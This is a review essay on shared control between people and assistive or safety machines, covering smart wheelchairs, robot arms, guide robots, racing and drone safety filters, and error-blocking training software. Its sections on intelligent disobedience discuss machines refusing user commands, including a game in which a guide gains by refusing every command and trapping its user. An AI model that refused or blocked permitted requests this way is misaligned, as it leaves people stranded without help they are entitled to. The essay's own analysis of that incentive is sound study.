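Wheelchair users often need to get close to things. The chair in Leblong and colleagues' trial was 62 centimetres wide, which leaves 14 centimetres on each side in a 90-centimetre doorway. If this chair stopped whenever anything came within 30 centimetres, it could only pass through openings wider than 122 centimetres. The software therefore has to use the chair's direction as well as its distance from objects. Tables are harder, because the user wants to drive under them. How and colleagues left doorways, tables and transfers to a bed for later tests.

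Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, did include a table, along with a lift, a parking space between two chairs, a hallway and an obstacle course. Their ten participants were care-home residents aged 62 to 98 with mild to moderate impairment. Five had already been turned down for a powered chair. A researcher with a second joystick stood nearby and imitated three kinds of smart chair:

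- a stopping chair, which slowed within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped within 30;
- a steering chair, which turned away from obstacles without slowing, as long as there was free space ahead;
- an automatic chair, which did all the driving unless the user told it to stop.

The residents did every task three times with each kind, for 45 runs each, and ranked the three kinds after each task. The table shows how many of the ten residents preferred each kind. The rest had no clear preference.

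| Task | Steering or stopping | Steering or automatic | Automatic or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 7 to 1 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| Table | 4 to 3 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 4 |
| Backing into a space | 5 to 1 | 6 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| Hallway | 5 to 1 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 3 |
| Obstacle course | 7 to 3 | 8 to 2 | 6 to 4 |
| All tasks | 28 to 9 | 26 to 17 | 26 to 18 |

Overall, residents clearly preferred steering to stopping. One said the stopping chair "stopped a lot" and left him to find a way round by trial and error. Another complained that "it takes hours to get in here". The advantage of steering nearly disappeared at the table, where people had to stop anyway. The automatic chair frightened some of them there, although it was moving slowly. They waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached over and tapped the table. One man, backing into a space, felt that the steering chair was spoiling a manoeuvre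 he could do himself.

In the hallway, which residents use all the time, more of them wanted the chair to drive. A man with Parkinson's disease said he would choose automatic driving when his symptoms made movement difficult, but wanted to drive himself at other times. So the best setting can change for the same person within a day. The most experienced driver in the group said he wouldn't use the system because it made no difference to his driving.

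These preferences come from only ten people, and from a chair that rarely made mistakes because a person was controlling it. The researchers also told this operator where each resident was supposed to go, so when the chair stopped at a table that was the destination, the operator could move it slowly closer. Without that information, a chair that stops for obstacles would leave its user 30 centimetres from the table at mealtimes.

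### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists call the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens the "sense of agency". According to one widely used theory, people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they see, and the feeling weakens when the two differ. The difference is obvious when a chair stops while its user is pushing the joystick forward. It is smaller when the chair changes direction slightly, which may help explain why residents preferred that response.

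Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured this with a robot arm. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide the arm to an object while software steered it along a straight line to the same object. The arm's direction was a mixture of the two commands:

movement = α·(software's command) + (1−α)·(person's command).

At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the software chooses the direction. If the software's direction is straight ahead and the person pushes equally hard to the left, the arm moves at an angle of 45° from the person's command at α = 0.5 and about 72° at α = 0.75. The arm moved only while the person used the joystick, so even at α = 1 they could stop it by letting go.

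Participants rated how well the arm obeyed them and how much they felt they were causing its movement. Both ratings fell as α rose. The arm also took shorter paths at high α, so people tended to feel less agency when performance was better. The correlation between path length and agency was only 0.52, however, and some people still felt in control while the software did most of the steering. Collier and colleagues also cite other experiments in which automation strengthened the sense of agency.

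In a second test, participants could set α themselves with a dial, before or during a trial. In two-thirds of trials, they didn't change the setting after the trial began. The average setting was close to 0.5 in 54% of trials, but the dial also started at 0.5, so this is weak evidence that people wanted an even split. The average was near full automation in about 20% of trials, and 5% of trials had no automation.

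Collier and colleagues recruited from the general population around their university and warn that their results don't apply directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. However, the studies of disabled users that they summarise are consistent with their results. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it work automatically. Automatic operation took much less effort, but those who steered were more satisfied afterwards. People with limited mobility who tried a feeding robot also tended to prefer the versions that took more effort and gave them more control. In *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025), a wheelchair user who had steered a robot arm said that "it did what it wanted".

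A designer can keep some of the help while giving the user more control by assisting only where precision matters. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) had people push a powered wheelchair from one doorway to another. The software first recorded each person's average path, then added steering towards it. In one version the steering was equally strong all the way, while in the other it faded to nothing halfway along and returned near the doorway. The two versions did equally well where accuracy mattered, but people felt more agency with the second. However, the participants walked behind the chair, and someone sitting in it might feel differently.

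People may most want control during risky tasks, which is also when designers most want to block the user's commands. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 young adults about household robots and found that the riskier a task seemed, the more they wanted to keep their sense of agency. Few had experience with robots, and the tasks were imagined, so the result is only suggestive.

### The guide dog's refusal

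Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse some commands, which is known as intelligent disobedience. If a blind person tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. It ignores the command to serve the person's wider aim of getting somewhere safely.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, proposes this refusal as a model for machines, using five steps from earlier work by Mirsky and Peter Stone. A guide robot must hold a standing goal, such as keeping the person safe. It must then work out what the person wants now and how they plan to get it. Next, it checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it looks for a way to resolve the conflict, such as a question, another route or a refusal.

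The third step lets the robot do more than an emergency stop can. Suppose a person asks for a left turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing they can't manage. A safety filter that checks one command at a time would allow the turn and then stop the robot at the crossing. A robot that recognised the plan could suggest a different route before the turn. The wheelchair at the care home table needs the same ability, since whether it should keep moving depends on what its user is trying to do.

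Mirsky ranks machines from level 0, with no autonomy, to level 5, with full autonomy, and describes what disobedience would mean at each level. A guide dog that refuses to cross a road is at level 2. A dog that pulls its owner around an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control of the path. At level 4, a machine might break one of its own limits, which would then no longer be a hard constraint. For example, a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. Mirsky also warns that people might exploit a machine's ability to disobey by persuading it to ignore its own safeguards, so that ability needs protection too.

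A robot and the person it serves may not have the same goal. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a resident with breathing problems who asks a robot for help to relax and tells it to fetch a bag. The robot offers chewing gum instead. When the resident insists on the bag, the robot concludes that it contains cigarettes and refuses. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone. Even if the robot is right about the cigarettes, the resident may care more about smoking than about the harm. Better sensors could correct a mistake about the bag's contents, but they couldn't resolve a disagreement about whether the resident should smoke.

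### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation mathematically. A person gives a command, and a guide either obeys or refuses. If the guide refuses, nothing changes and the person can give another command. A command can reach the goal, cause harm or do neither. The person can recognise commands that reach the goal but can't tell harmful commands from those that do neither. The guide can tell all three apart.

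| Command | If the guide obeys | If the guide refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | person +1, guide 0 | person 0, guide −1 |
| Causes harm | person −1, guide −1 | person 0, guide +1 |
| Does neither | person 0, guide 0 | person 0, guide −1 |

When there is only one move to make, the guide's best strategy is to refuse harmful commands and obey all others, because it loses a point for a needless refusal. Knowing this, the person gives a command that reaches the goal, if there is one, and gets +1. If there isn't, the person can get at most 0, but can safely try any command because the guide will refuse the harmful ones.

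Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a group of situations from which no command reaches the goal and every harmless command leads to another situation in the group. For example, a blind person might be in a courtyard whose only exits open onto roads too dangerous to cross. The guide lets the person walk around the courtyard and refuses every attempt to leave, so the person stays safe but never reaches their destination. A wheelchair stuck in a corner is in a smaller trap of the same kind if its software blocks every way out.

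The guide in the game does well in a trap, since it earns a point for each harmful command it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the person can prevent this by insisting on commands that lead to the goal, because the guide loses a point each time it refuses one. Working backwards from the goal, they conclude that the pair will reach it in a finite number of steps if a safe route exists, and that if there is none, the pair was in a trap from the start.

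That conclusion is less secure when the goal is several steps away, because the person may not know which commands lead towards it. Suppose three of the four possible commands are harmful, the fourth leads to the last step before the goal, and the person keeps picking at random. A guide that refuses everything gains a point three times out of four and loses one the fourth time, an average of half a point per command for as long as the person keeps trying. A guide that allows the useful command collects three points on average before the pair moves on, so refusing everything scores higher in the long run. One remedy is to give the guide nothing for a correct refusal and still take away a point for harm or a needless refusal. The guide then gains nothing by holding the person back.

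### When the guide isn't sure

Unlike any real dog or robot, the guide in the game always recognises harm. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a faulty guide might obey a harmful command. Uncertainty also changes the best strategy.

Suppose a command will either get the person to the goal, worth +1, or harm them, worth −1, and a refusal is worth 0. If the chance of harm is q, obeying is worth on average

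(1−q)·1 + q·(−1) = 1 − 2q.

This is above 0 as long as q is below one half, so a guide that cares only about the person's payoff should obey even if it thinks there is a 45% chance of harm. That would be absurd at a road crossing, and the reason is that the game treats being hit by a car as no worse than arriving is good. If harm is worth −H, the guide should obey only while

q < 1/(1+H).

For a harm H of −100, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. When an unsure guide should refuse depends largely on H, but the size of H doesn't matter for a guide that is never wrong, because it refuses every harmful command anyway.

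The risk at which a robot should refuse a command also depends on what happens after the refusal, even when the possible injury is the same. At a crossing, a guide robot can usually wait for the car to pass. If arriving slightly later is still worth 0.95 and the later crossing is safe, the robot should go now only if the chance of harm is below 0.05/101, or about 1 in 2,000. In a corridor, a refusal may leave a wheelchair user stranded. If being stranded is worth −4, the limit rises to 5/101, or about 5%.

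How often such a guide would be wrong depends on its detector's error rates. The detector described earlier catches 95% of dangers and goes off in 1% of safe situations, so if 1 command in 100 is dangerous, 49% of its alarms are correct. If harm is scored at −1 and refusal at 0, the guide should obey even when the alarm goes off. If harm is scored at −100, it should refuse, although about half of its refusals will be mistaken and the person at the kerb can't tell which ones.

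### Reasons for a refusal, and who may override it

When a machine refuses a command, the user needs to know why, if only to judge whether the refusal is a mistake. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine shouldn't be able to refuse commands unless it can justify the refusal. It should explain why it chose to refuse and why it didn't choose the alternatives. If it refuses on safety grounds, it should provide an analysis of the danger. If it can't do the task, it should report what it tried and what happened.

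Slavkovik and colleagues would let people override only some of a robot's refusals. No one can override a refusal when the task is impossible. Users could override a refusal that protects only themselves, because they can accept that risk, but not one that protects other people, who haven't agreed to it. In an emergency, people should be able to override a refusal that protects the machine or keeps it on schedule. Users could also insist on something illegal or unethical if they understand what they are doing and accept liability for it.

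One of the residents in the wheelchair study made nearly the same distinction. She wanted the chair to go where she told it to, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone. The distinction is hard to make in practice. Leblong and colleagues cite a study in which 7.6% of the people involved in wheelchair accidents were bystanders hit by a chair. The guide dog's case is also unclear. Slavkovik and colleagues at first say that the person should have no power to override a refusal at a crossing, but their general rule would allow it if only that person were in danger. A driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian may hit someone else, so the case for denying an override is stronger on a busy road than on an empty path with a hole in it.

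Explanations also take time and attention. At a kerb, "car from the left" is about as much as anyone can use, so fuller explanations have to wait. In the care homes, one man kept asking why the chair was sending him a different way, while a woman who heard its explanations all day was "just tired of hearing that voice". A short reason with more detail on request might suit both.

An override helps only people who can tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one. The residents who knew their route rejected nearly all of the wrong prompts and followed most of the right ones, while those who didn't know it followed up to 60% of the wrong ones. The prompts gave directions rather than refusing commands, but someone who trusts a wrong direction may well accept a mistaken refusal too, and stay stuck despite having an override. A chair that steers around the obstacle, or calls a member of staff after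 a minute without moving, would help such a person more than an override button.

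## A racing-simulator trial of two ways to block a driver

The care-home residents preferred a chair that steered round obstacles to one that stopped. Both chairs blocked the user's command, so people care how a machine blocks them as well as whether it does. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. It compared software that takes over at the last possible moment with software that makes smaller corrections slightly earlier.

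### How the software measures danger

Both versions are safety filters that check the driver's steering and pedal commands. The check starts from a margin g(x), the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. Here x is the current situation, including the car's position and speed. The margin becomes negative when the car leaves the track or hits another car, and either counts as a failure.

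Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, because a car 60 metres from a wall can stop easily at 50 km/h but not at 150 km/h. The filters therefore use a safety value, V(x), which is the smallest margin the car will have if the software controls it as safely as possible from now on. The software can still prevent a failure if V(x) is zero or more, but not if it is below zero.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a barrier at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs about 56 metres to stop. When the car is 66 metres from the barrier, the margin is 66 metres, but V(x) is 10 because the hardest braking would stop the car 10 metres short of the barrier.

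A related score, Q(x,u), rates a single action u. It is the smallest future margin if the car carries out u for one step, which lasts a thirtieth of a second, and the software does its best after that. In the example, full braking scores 10, the same as V(x). Coasting for one step uses up a metre of road, so it scores 9. If x′ is the situation that the action leads to, then

Q(x,u) = min{g(x), V(x′)},

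and V(x) is the highest Q(x,u) that any available action can achieve.

### The last-resort filter and the human-centred filter

The last-resort filter does nothing while V(x) is above zero. When V(x) reaches zero, the filter applies the action with the highest Q, whatever the driver is doing. The F-16's ground-collision system also waits until almost the last moment and then flies its own recovery.

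The human-centred filter applies the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x),

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If V(x) is 10 and γ is 0.7, the action has to score at least 7. Coasting in the example scores 9, so the filter would leave it alone. It would replace an action that scored 6 with the nearest one that scored at least 7, even if some other action scored 10. If the value then fell to 7, the next action would have to score at least 4.9, and the one after that at least 3.43. This lower limit keeps shrinking but never drops below zero, so in theory the car can always still be saved. The filter also never runs out of permitted actions, because the safest one always scores V(x) itself.

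In the barrier example, the two filters brake at different times. A driver who coasts towards the barrier loses a metre of V(x) at each step. With γ at 0.7, the human-centred filter allows this until V(x) falls below 3.3 metres, when a metre is more than 30% of what remains. It then brakes at about 30% of full force, increases to about half on the next step, and passes 90% within a quarter of a second. The last-resort filter waits about a tenth of a second longer and then applies full braking immediately.

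Raising γ makes the human-centred filter act earlier and more gradually. At γ = 0.9, it would begin braking when V(x) fell below 10 metres, a third of a second before the last-resort filter, and would take about 0.7 seconds to reach 90% of full force. The ride is smoother, but the driver loses some control sooner and more often. At γ = 0, the filter allows any action from which the car can still recover, so drivers keep as much control as possible but feel sharper corrections.

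Oh and colleagues set γ to 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They then had a program drive in place of a person for ten minutes at each of ten values of γ from 0 to 0.9. As γ rose, the car moved more smoothly, but the filter changed the program's commands by larger amounts. A score that weighted the size of the changes and two measures of smoothness equally was best at 0.7. Someone who cared more about control than smoothness would want a lower value. The program couldn't respond to the filter's corrections the way a person would.

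### Learning the safety value

Exact methods for calculating V(x) can handle only about six variables, but these filters used 133 numbers to describe each situation, including speed, tyre slip, the shape of the track ahead and the position of the nearest car. Oh and colleagues instead trained neural networks to estimate Q and choose the safest action. The networks learned by trial and error in the simulator, which took more than three weeks. To give them enough practice with danger, the researchers designed the training to steer the car into it, often at full throttle because people tend to brake too late for corners.

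Since the network only estimates Q, the theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to the simulator. When the human-centred filter searched every possible action for the nearest one that the network rated as safe, errors in the estimates made the car fail too often. The final version considers only 2,000 actions on a straight line between the driver's command and the safest action. This makes it less vulnerable to those errors, but it can miss an acceptable action off the line that is closer to what the driver wanted.

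### How the trial worked

Participants drove a BMW racing car round the Silverstone circuit in the simulator Assetto Corsa, using a steering wheel and pedals. They shared the track with a slower Mazda, which encouraged them to overtake. Most had ordinary driving experience but had never raced.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups with similar average experience. One group of 29 drove with the human-centred filter, another 29 with the last-resort filter, and 25 with no filter. Each person drove for 5 minutes without help, 10 minutes with their group's filter, if any, and another 5 minutes without help. Before the 10-minute session, the researchers told everyone, including the 25 who got no help, that they might get help from an AI. This made it less likely that a difference between groups would arise merely because some people believed they had an assistant.

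After each session, participants rated their confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction. The table compares the human-centred group with the other two in the 10-minute session.

| Measure | Compared with the last-resort filter | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | less often, not significant | significantly less often |
| Collisions with the other car | fewer, not significant | fewer, not significant |
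| Confidence in driving safely | higher, not significant | significantly higher |
| Feeling of control | significantly stronger | weaker, not significant |
| Feeling of smoothness | significantly better | worse, not significant |
| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |

### Safety and control

The human-centred filter kept failures close to zero. The last-resort filter used the same network to judge danger, which may be why the two differed little in safety. Collisions were harder to prevent than running off the track, because the other car could cause one. Oh and colleagues suspect that they undercounted collisions among drivers without a filter, who often overtook too fast and left the track before they could collide.

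Drivers felt more in control with the human-centred filter than with the last-resort filter, even though it acted for 30.3% of the session compared with 19.7%. This is probably because it made smaller changes. Steering, throttle and brake each ran from −1 to 1, and the researchers measured the distance between the driver's settings and those the car carried out. The average distance was 0.184 with the human-centred filter and 0.305 with the last-resort filter.

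It isn't entirely clear whether these averages include the times when a filter did nothing. If they do, as the graphs suggest, the average correction was about 0.61 with the human-centred filter and 1.55 with the last-resort filter. If they don't, the two filters changed the controls by almost the same total amount, but the human-centred one spread the changes over more time. Either way, drivers noticed large, sudden changes more than frequent small ones. Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control in the second session than in the first.

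Oh and colleagues conclude that the human-centred filter "does not compromise" control or comfort compared with driving unaided. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for both. With groups of 29 and 25, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

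The comfort results also come from a simulator whose seat didn't move. The human-centred filter caused significantly less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) than the last-resort filter, but participants could only see the difference on the screen and feel it through the wheel. In a real car, sudden braking throws the driver forward, so the gap in comfort might be larger.

Satisfaction was the only rating on which the human-centred filter significantly beat both alternatives. This may be partly because drivers enjoyed finishing more of the race. After every failure, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, so drivers with no filter spent more time starting again.

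None of the differences in lap times was significant. In the second session, only the human-centred group averaged under three minutes on its final lap. In the third session, when nobody had help, both groups that had used a filter slowed down and were slightly slower than the group that never had one. They may have come to rely on the help, but this could also be chance.

### Arrows, but no warnings

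No group received only warnings, so the trial shows which of the two blocks drivers prefer, but not whether either is better than a warning alone.

The trial also didn't test a block by itself, because arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change whenever a filter changed a command. The arrows may have helped people understand and accept the corrections, perhaps more with small, gradual changes than with a sudden takeover. Trials without the arrows would be needed to find out. The arrows couldn't work as warnings, because they appeared only when the software was already correcting the driver.

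All three groups also saw arrowheads along the recommended path, coloured green for accelerating and red for slowing down. The drivers without a filter therefore had advice about when to brake, but they still left the track significantly more often than those with the human-centred filter. This is weak evidence against relying on advice alone, because the arrowheads marked the normal way round the circuit and didn't warn that a crash was close or give any information about the other car.

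### A maze with a guaranteed block

In the racing trial, the block depended on an uncertain estimate of danger. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* by using a much simpler machine. At Aalto University in Finland, 66 participants used a joystick to guide a small circle through an on-screen maze to a series of goals. Each person did this with and without help, with two minutes of practice before each, and half had help first.

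The circle had momentum, so it kept drifting after the person let go of the joystick. But its movement followed a simple known formula, so the researchers could calculate in advance a set of positions and speeds from which it could always avoid the walls. At every step, the software applied the acceleration closest to the person's command that kept the circle within that set. This works much like the racing filter with γ at 0, but uses an exact calculation instead of a learned estimate.

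Nobody hit a wall with the software on. Participants also finished faster with it, even though the comparison excluded the time they lost to collisions without it. They found the task less demanding and felt safer. One participant reported choosing slower, more cautious routes without help and "more aggressive (and shorter)" ones with it.

Participants also agreed more strongly that the circle followed their actions accurately when the software was on, though it was changing some of those actions. In the racing trial, by contrast, drivers with no filter felt most in control. The results may differ because a mistake made without the software in the maze sent the circle back to an earlier point. People may have experienced that as a loss of control, while the block let them continue roughly where they wanted to go.

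Drivers gained speed at least partly by taking more risks, which is safe only if the block always works. Drivers who used the software first were also slower once it was removed than those who started without it, even though they had already practised the task. Chaubey and colleagues take this as a possible sign of reliance on the software.

Chaubey and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. The operator had to move a 19-millimetre peg between blocks 32 millimetres apart, which left 6.5 millimetres on each side. The software allowed for position errors of up to 3 millimetres, and the peg touched nothing in five attempts. That is too few attempts to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the calculation can work despite some error in a real machine.

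### Guiding the pilot's hand or changing the command

Teleoperation, the remote control of robots, allows a more direct comparison of softer and harder measures. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, had 12 people fly a simulated drone among 45 trees and photograph four targets. Each person flew four times with each of four kinds of control: no help, haptic guidance, a block, and both together. The researchers moved the trees and targets between flights so that nobody could memorise the course.

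The software constantly calculated the safe command closest to the pilot's. With haptic guidance, the joystick pushed the pilot's hand towards that command, with a force proportional to the difference, but the drone still followed the pilot's command. With the block, the drone carried out the safe command and the pilot felt no push. With both, the drone carried out the safe command and the joystick also pushed. All three used the same calculation, so the comparison is unusually fair.

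The pilots crashed on 26 of 48 flights without help and on 8 of 48 with haptic guidance, a reduction of about 70%. They never crashed with the block, whether or not it was combined with guidance. Average speed on the successful flights did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the block slowed the pilots down.

However, the simulator gave the software the exact position of every tree, so the block never acted on a false alarm. On a real drone, a faulty sensor might cause the block to stop the drone from moving, or to steer it into a real tree while avoiding one that isn't there. The block would lose its advantage over guidance if such mistakes caused a crash on more than one flight in six.

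Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each pilot's commands differed from the safe ones. The gap was largest with the block alone and significantly smaller when the joystick also pushed. A pilot whose drone is blocked can keep steering at a tree and may not realise that the software is preventing a crash. The push makes the intervention obvious. If the block then failed, a pilot already steering towards safety would be in a better position than one still steering at the tree.

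The gap was smaller still with guidance alone or with no help, but that comparison is misleading because it covers only successful flights. Without a block, a flight could succeed only if the pilot mostly gave safe commands. Comparing the two kinds of block is fairer, since every flight with either one succeeded.

The effect of guidance also depends on the direction of the force. *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 study, tested 12 people flying a drone in a simulated hallway. It found that a force towards the nearest safe command made flying safer and less demanding than flying without any force, and no less efficient.

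### When help gets in the way

Zhang and colleagues found a clear advantage for the block, but Baek, Chang and Ramos (2022), in *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, got more mixed results. Their operators wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated two-wheeled robot by leaning. A device could push on the operator's torso as the robot neared an obstacle, and the software could also turn the robot away by itself. The software only added these turns to the operator's steering, so the robot could still hit obstacles.

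Five people drove two courses they had learned beforehand. The table gives their collisions alongside the drone crashes.

| Test | No help | Force on the operator | Software corrects the command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, crashes in 48 flights | 26 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Baek and colleagues, fixed obstacles, collisions in 25 runs | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Baek and colleagues, moving obstacles, collisions in 25 runs | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

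The automatic turns seemed to help with fixed obstacles, but operators did best without assistance when the obstacles moved, because they had learned when to go and the corrections disturbed their timing. The numbers are so small that chance could explain much of this pattern, but the operators also reported more frustration when the robot turned unexpectedly.

Seven people drove unfamiliar courses, and the combination of force and automatic turns gave the best results. On a dimly lit course, it reduced collisions from 0.71 to 0.17 per run and raised the share of successful runs from 62% to 88%. On a course with 60 randomly moving obstacles, 27% of runs succeeded without help and 35% with both kinds of help. Force alone gave the lowest success rate on that course, probably because people had no attention left to interpret it.

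In the combined version, the force began 25% further from an obstacle than the automatic turning did, so operators could feel which way the robot was about to turn and resist if they disagreed.

### Warnings without a block

Several teleoperation studies have tested warnings that apply no force to the operator, but they compared these warnings with no warning rather than with a block.

*An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Priyadarshan, Pericu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people drove a real wheeled robot through an indoor obstacle course from another room. With only the front and rear cameras, they averaged 0.75 collisions and 56 seconds per run. A map of the surroundings cut these averages to 0.20 collisions and 45 seconds. When the hand controllers also vibrated as the robot came within 85 centimetres of an obstacle,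 the average time fell to 42 seconds, but collisions rose to 0.30 per run.

That increase is only from four collisions to six, so it may be chance. Priyadarshan and colleagues suggest the vibration encouraged people to drive faster. People in the maze also took more risks when they had help, but there the block caught their mistakes. A driver who gets only a warning can lose some of its safety benefit by taking more risks.

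Warnings can also slow people down. *In-Device Feedback in Immersive Head-Mounted Displays for Distance Perception During Teleoperation* (2022) reports that lights and vibrations showing the distance to walls reduced collisions in four driving tasks but made people take longer in three tasks. A warning's effect on speed may depend on how cautious people already are and how much attention the signal requires.

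The type of task matters too. In *HARMONI*, Sripada, Khan and colleagues (2025) used force to guide 20 people along a planned path as they drove a real robot and then picked up an object with its arm. People completed the arm task significantly faster with guidance, but it made no significant difference to driving time. The force guided people along a route instead of only signalling danger, so it is closer to the guidance in the drone study than to a vibrating controller.

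None of these experiments compares a plain warning with a block that uses the same measure of danger. The racing simulator could make this comparison by adding a trial that sounds an alarm when V(x) falls below a set level and leaves the controls alone. The main difficulty would be timing, because the driver needs time to react. In the barrier example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres first, so the alarm would have to start at a V(x) of 45 metres, while the human-centred filter can wait until 3.3 metres.

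Skilled racing drivers brake as late as they can, so an alarm that early would sound before many corners they were about to take safely. They would probably learn to ignore it, as the fighter pilots did. A novice who brakes early would hear fewer false alarms but might still need the time an early alarm gives. Oh and colleagues propose adding coaching signals that come before the filter acts, leaving the filter as a backup for when the driver doesn't respond.

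## What operators learn and lose when a machine corrects them

In both the racing simulator and the maze, people who had used a block were slightly slower without it than people who had started out unaided, though the difference in the racing trial could be due to chance. But operators sometimes have to manage without the machine's help. The F-16 that lost power in South Korea also lost its ground-collision protection, and the pilots of Air France flight 447 had to fly by hand just when the computers had stopped enforcing the stall limit.

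### Taking the help away

Researchers can use a withdrawal test to separate what people have learned from what the machine's help adds. They measure how well people do unaided, let them practise with the machine's help, take the help away and measure again. A second group has to practise for just as long without help, because most people improve with practice anyway.

Suppose drivers in both groups start with 10 collisions per hour. The helped group has 1 collision per hour while the help is on and 7 after it ends, and the other group ends with 5. The helped drivers therefore learn two-fifths less than they would have from ordinary practice. A study would miss this loss if it stopped while the help was on, when collisions were down 90%, or if it compared the helped group only with its own starting point, which would show some learning.

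A driver may still compensate for a steering force in the first seconds after it disappears. This aftereffect can fade quickly, so only a later test shows what the driver has kept or lost. That test may also reveal reliance, the habit of leaving a task to the machine.

*A robotic wheelchair trainer* (Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer, 2010) describes two psychological theories that predict opposite effects of help on learning. According to the guidance hypothesis, too much help impairs learning because the learner never has to work out how to correct an error. A driver whose car always returns itself to the middle of the lane doesn't learn how much steering is needed to correct a drift. According to the challenge point theory, people learn most when a task is hard for them but not too hard. A beginner who crashes three seconds into every attempt practises only those three seconds,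 and a block that prevents the crash lets the beginner practise the rest of the task.

Both can be true of the same block, if it takes useful errors away from a skilled operator and spares a beginner useless ones.

### Blocking beginners' mistakes in an office program

The best-known experiments on blocking errors during training used a word processor. In the early 1980s, researchers at IBM watched beginners get lost in advanced functions they had opened by accident. Carroll (1983), in *Presentation and Form in User Interface Architecture*, describes a training version of the program that disabled the options that led to the seven or eight most damaging errors but left the menus looking the same. If a learner chose a disabled option, the program displayed a message that it was not available on the training system, and the learner could immediately choose something else.

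*Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (Carroll and Carrithers, 1984) reports that a training version of a program, which blocked certain errors, made learning more efficient in two experiments. People learned by trying things out in one and by following a manual in the other. According to the companion paper, *Training wheels in a user interface*, learners using the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version blocked.

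Besides saving that time, people with the training version learned more. By the end, they could type and print a simple letter more than twice as fast as the others, and they scored better on a test of how the system worked. The share of their time spent on errors also fell further during the experiment than the others' did. More than 90% of that extra improvement came from errors that the program did not block, so Carroll concluded that people with the training version had come to understand the system better.

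A later experiment came closer to a withdrawal test by moving people from the training version to the full program. They handled its advanced editing functions better than people who had trained on the full program from the start. *A Review on Error-Inclusive Approaches to Software Documentation and Training* (Van der Meij and Flacke, 2020) found that designs of this kind usually speed up training, but that few studies report what happens afterwards, and their results conflict.

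Good evidence also supports letting learners make mistakes. In error management training, people explore a program with little instruction and are told that errors are a good way to learn. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies, mostly of software training, with 2,183 people in total. On average, people trained this way performed 0.44 standard deviations better than those trained in other ways, so the average person in the first group did better than about 67% of the second. On tasks of a different kind from those in training, the advantage was 0.80 standard deviations, or better than about 79%. In *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, people whose training steered them away from errors did better during practice but worse on new tasks afterwards, which is why studies should also test people after training ends.

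These findings conflict less with the IBM results than they seem to. Training that avoids errors often consists of step-by-step instructions, so learners may never try the wrong option. With the IBM program, they could try it, and then they saw a message to leave it alone for now. The block let them make the mistake without its consequences, whereas a steering system that silently corrects a driver removes both the mistake and its consequences.

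Mistakes in a word processor also waste only minutes. Drivers and pilots can make such harmless mistakes in a simulator, but not on the road or in the air.

### A lunar lander with a safety filter

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, tested a block on a simulated lunar lander, which most beginners can't control. Their 20 participants flew it with two joysticks, one for the main thruster and one for the side thrusters. If the lander tilts too far, the main thruster no longer holds it up. An attempt succeeded if the lander crossed a line on the screen without crashing. One course was open, another had moving obstacles, and the third led through a narrow gap.

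The safety software continually calculated the thrust that would best keep the lander upright and away from obstacles, without any information about where the person wanted to go. It applied that thrust itself when the lander was close to an obstacle. Otherwise, it only checked whether the person's command pointed in roughly the same direction as the calculated thrust. To do this, it multiplied the two main-thruster settings together, did the same for the side thrusters, and added the results. The person's command went through unless the total was negative, in which case the thrusters cut out.

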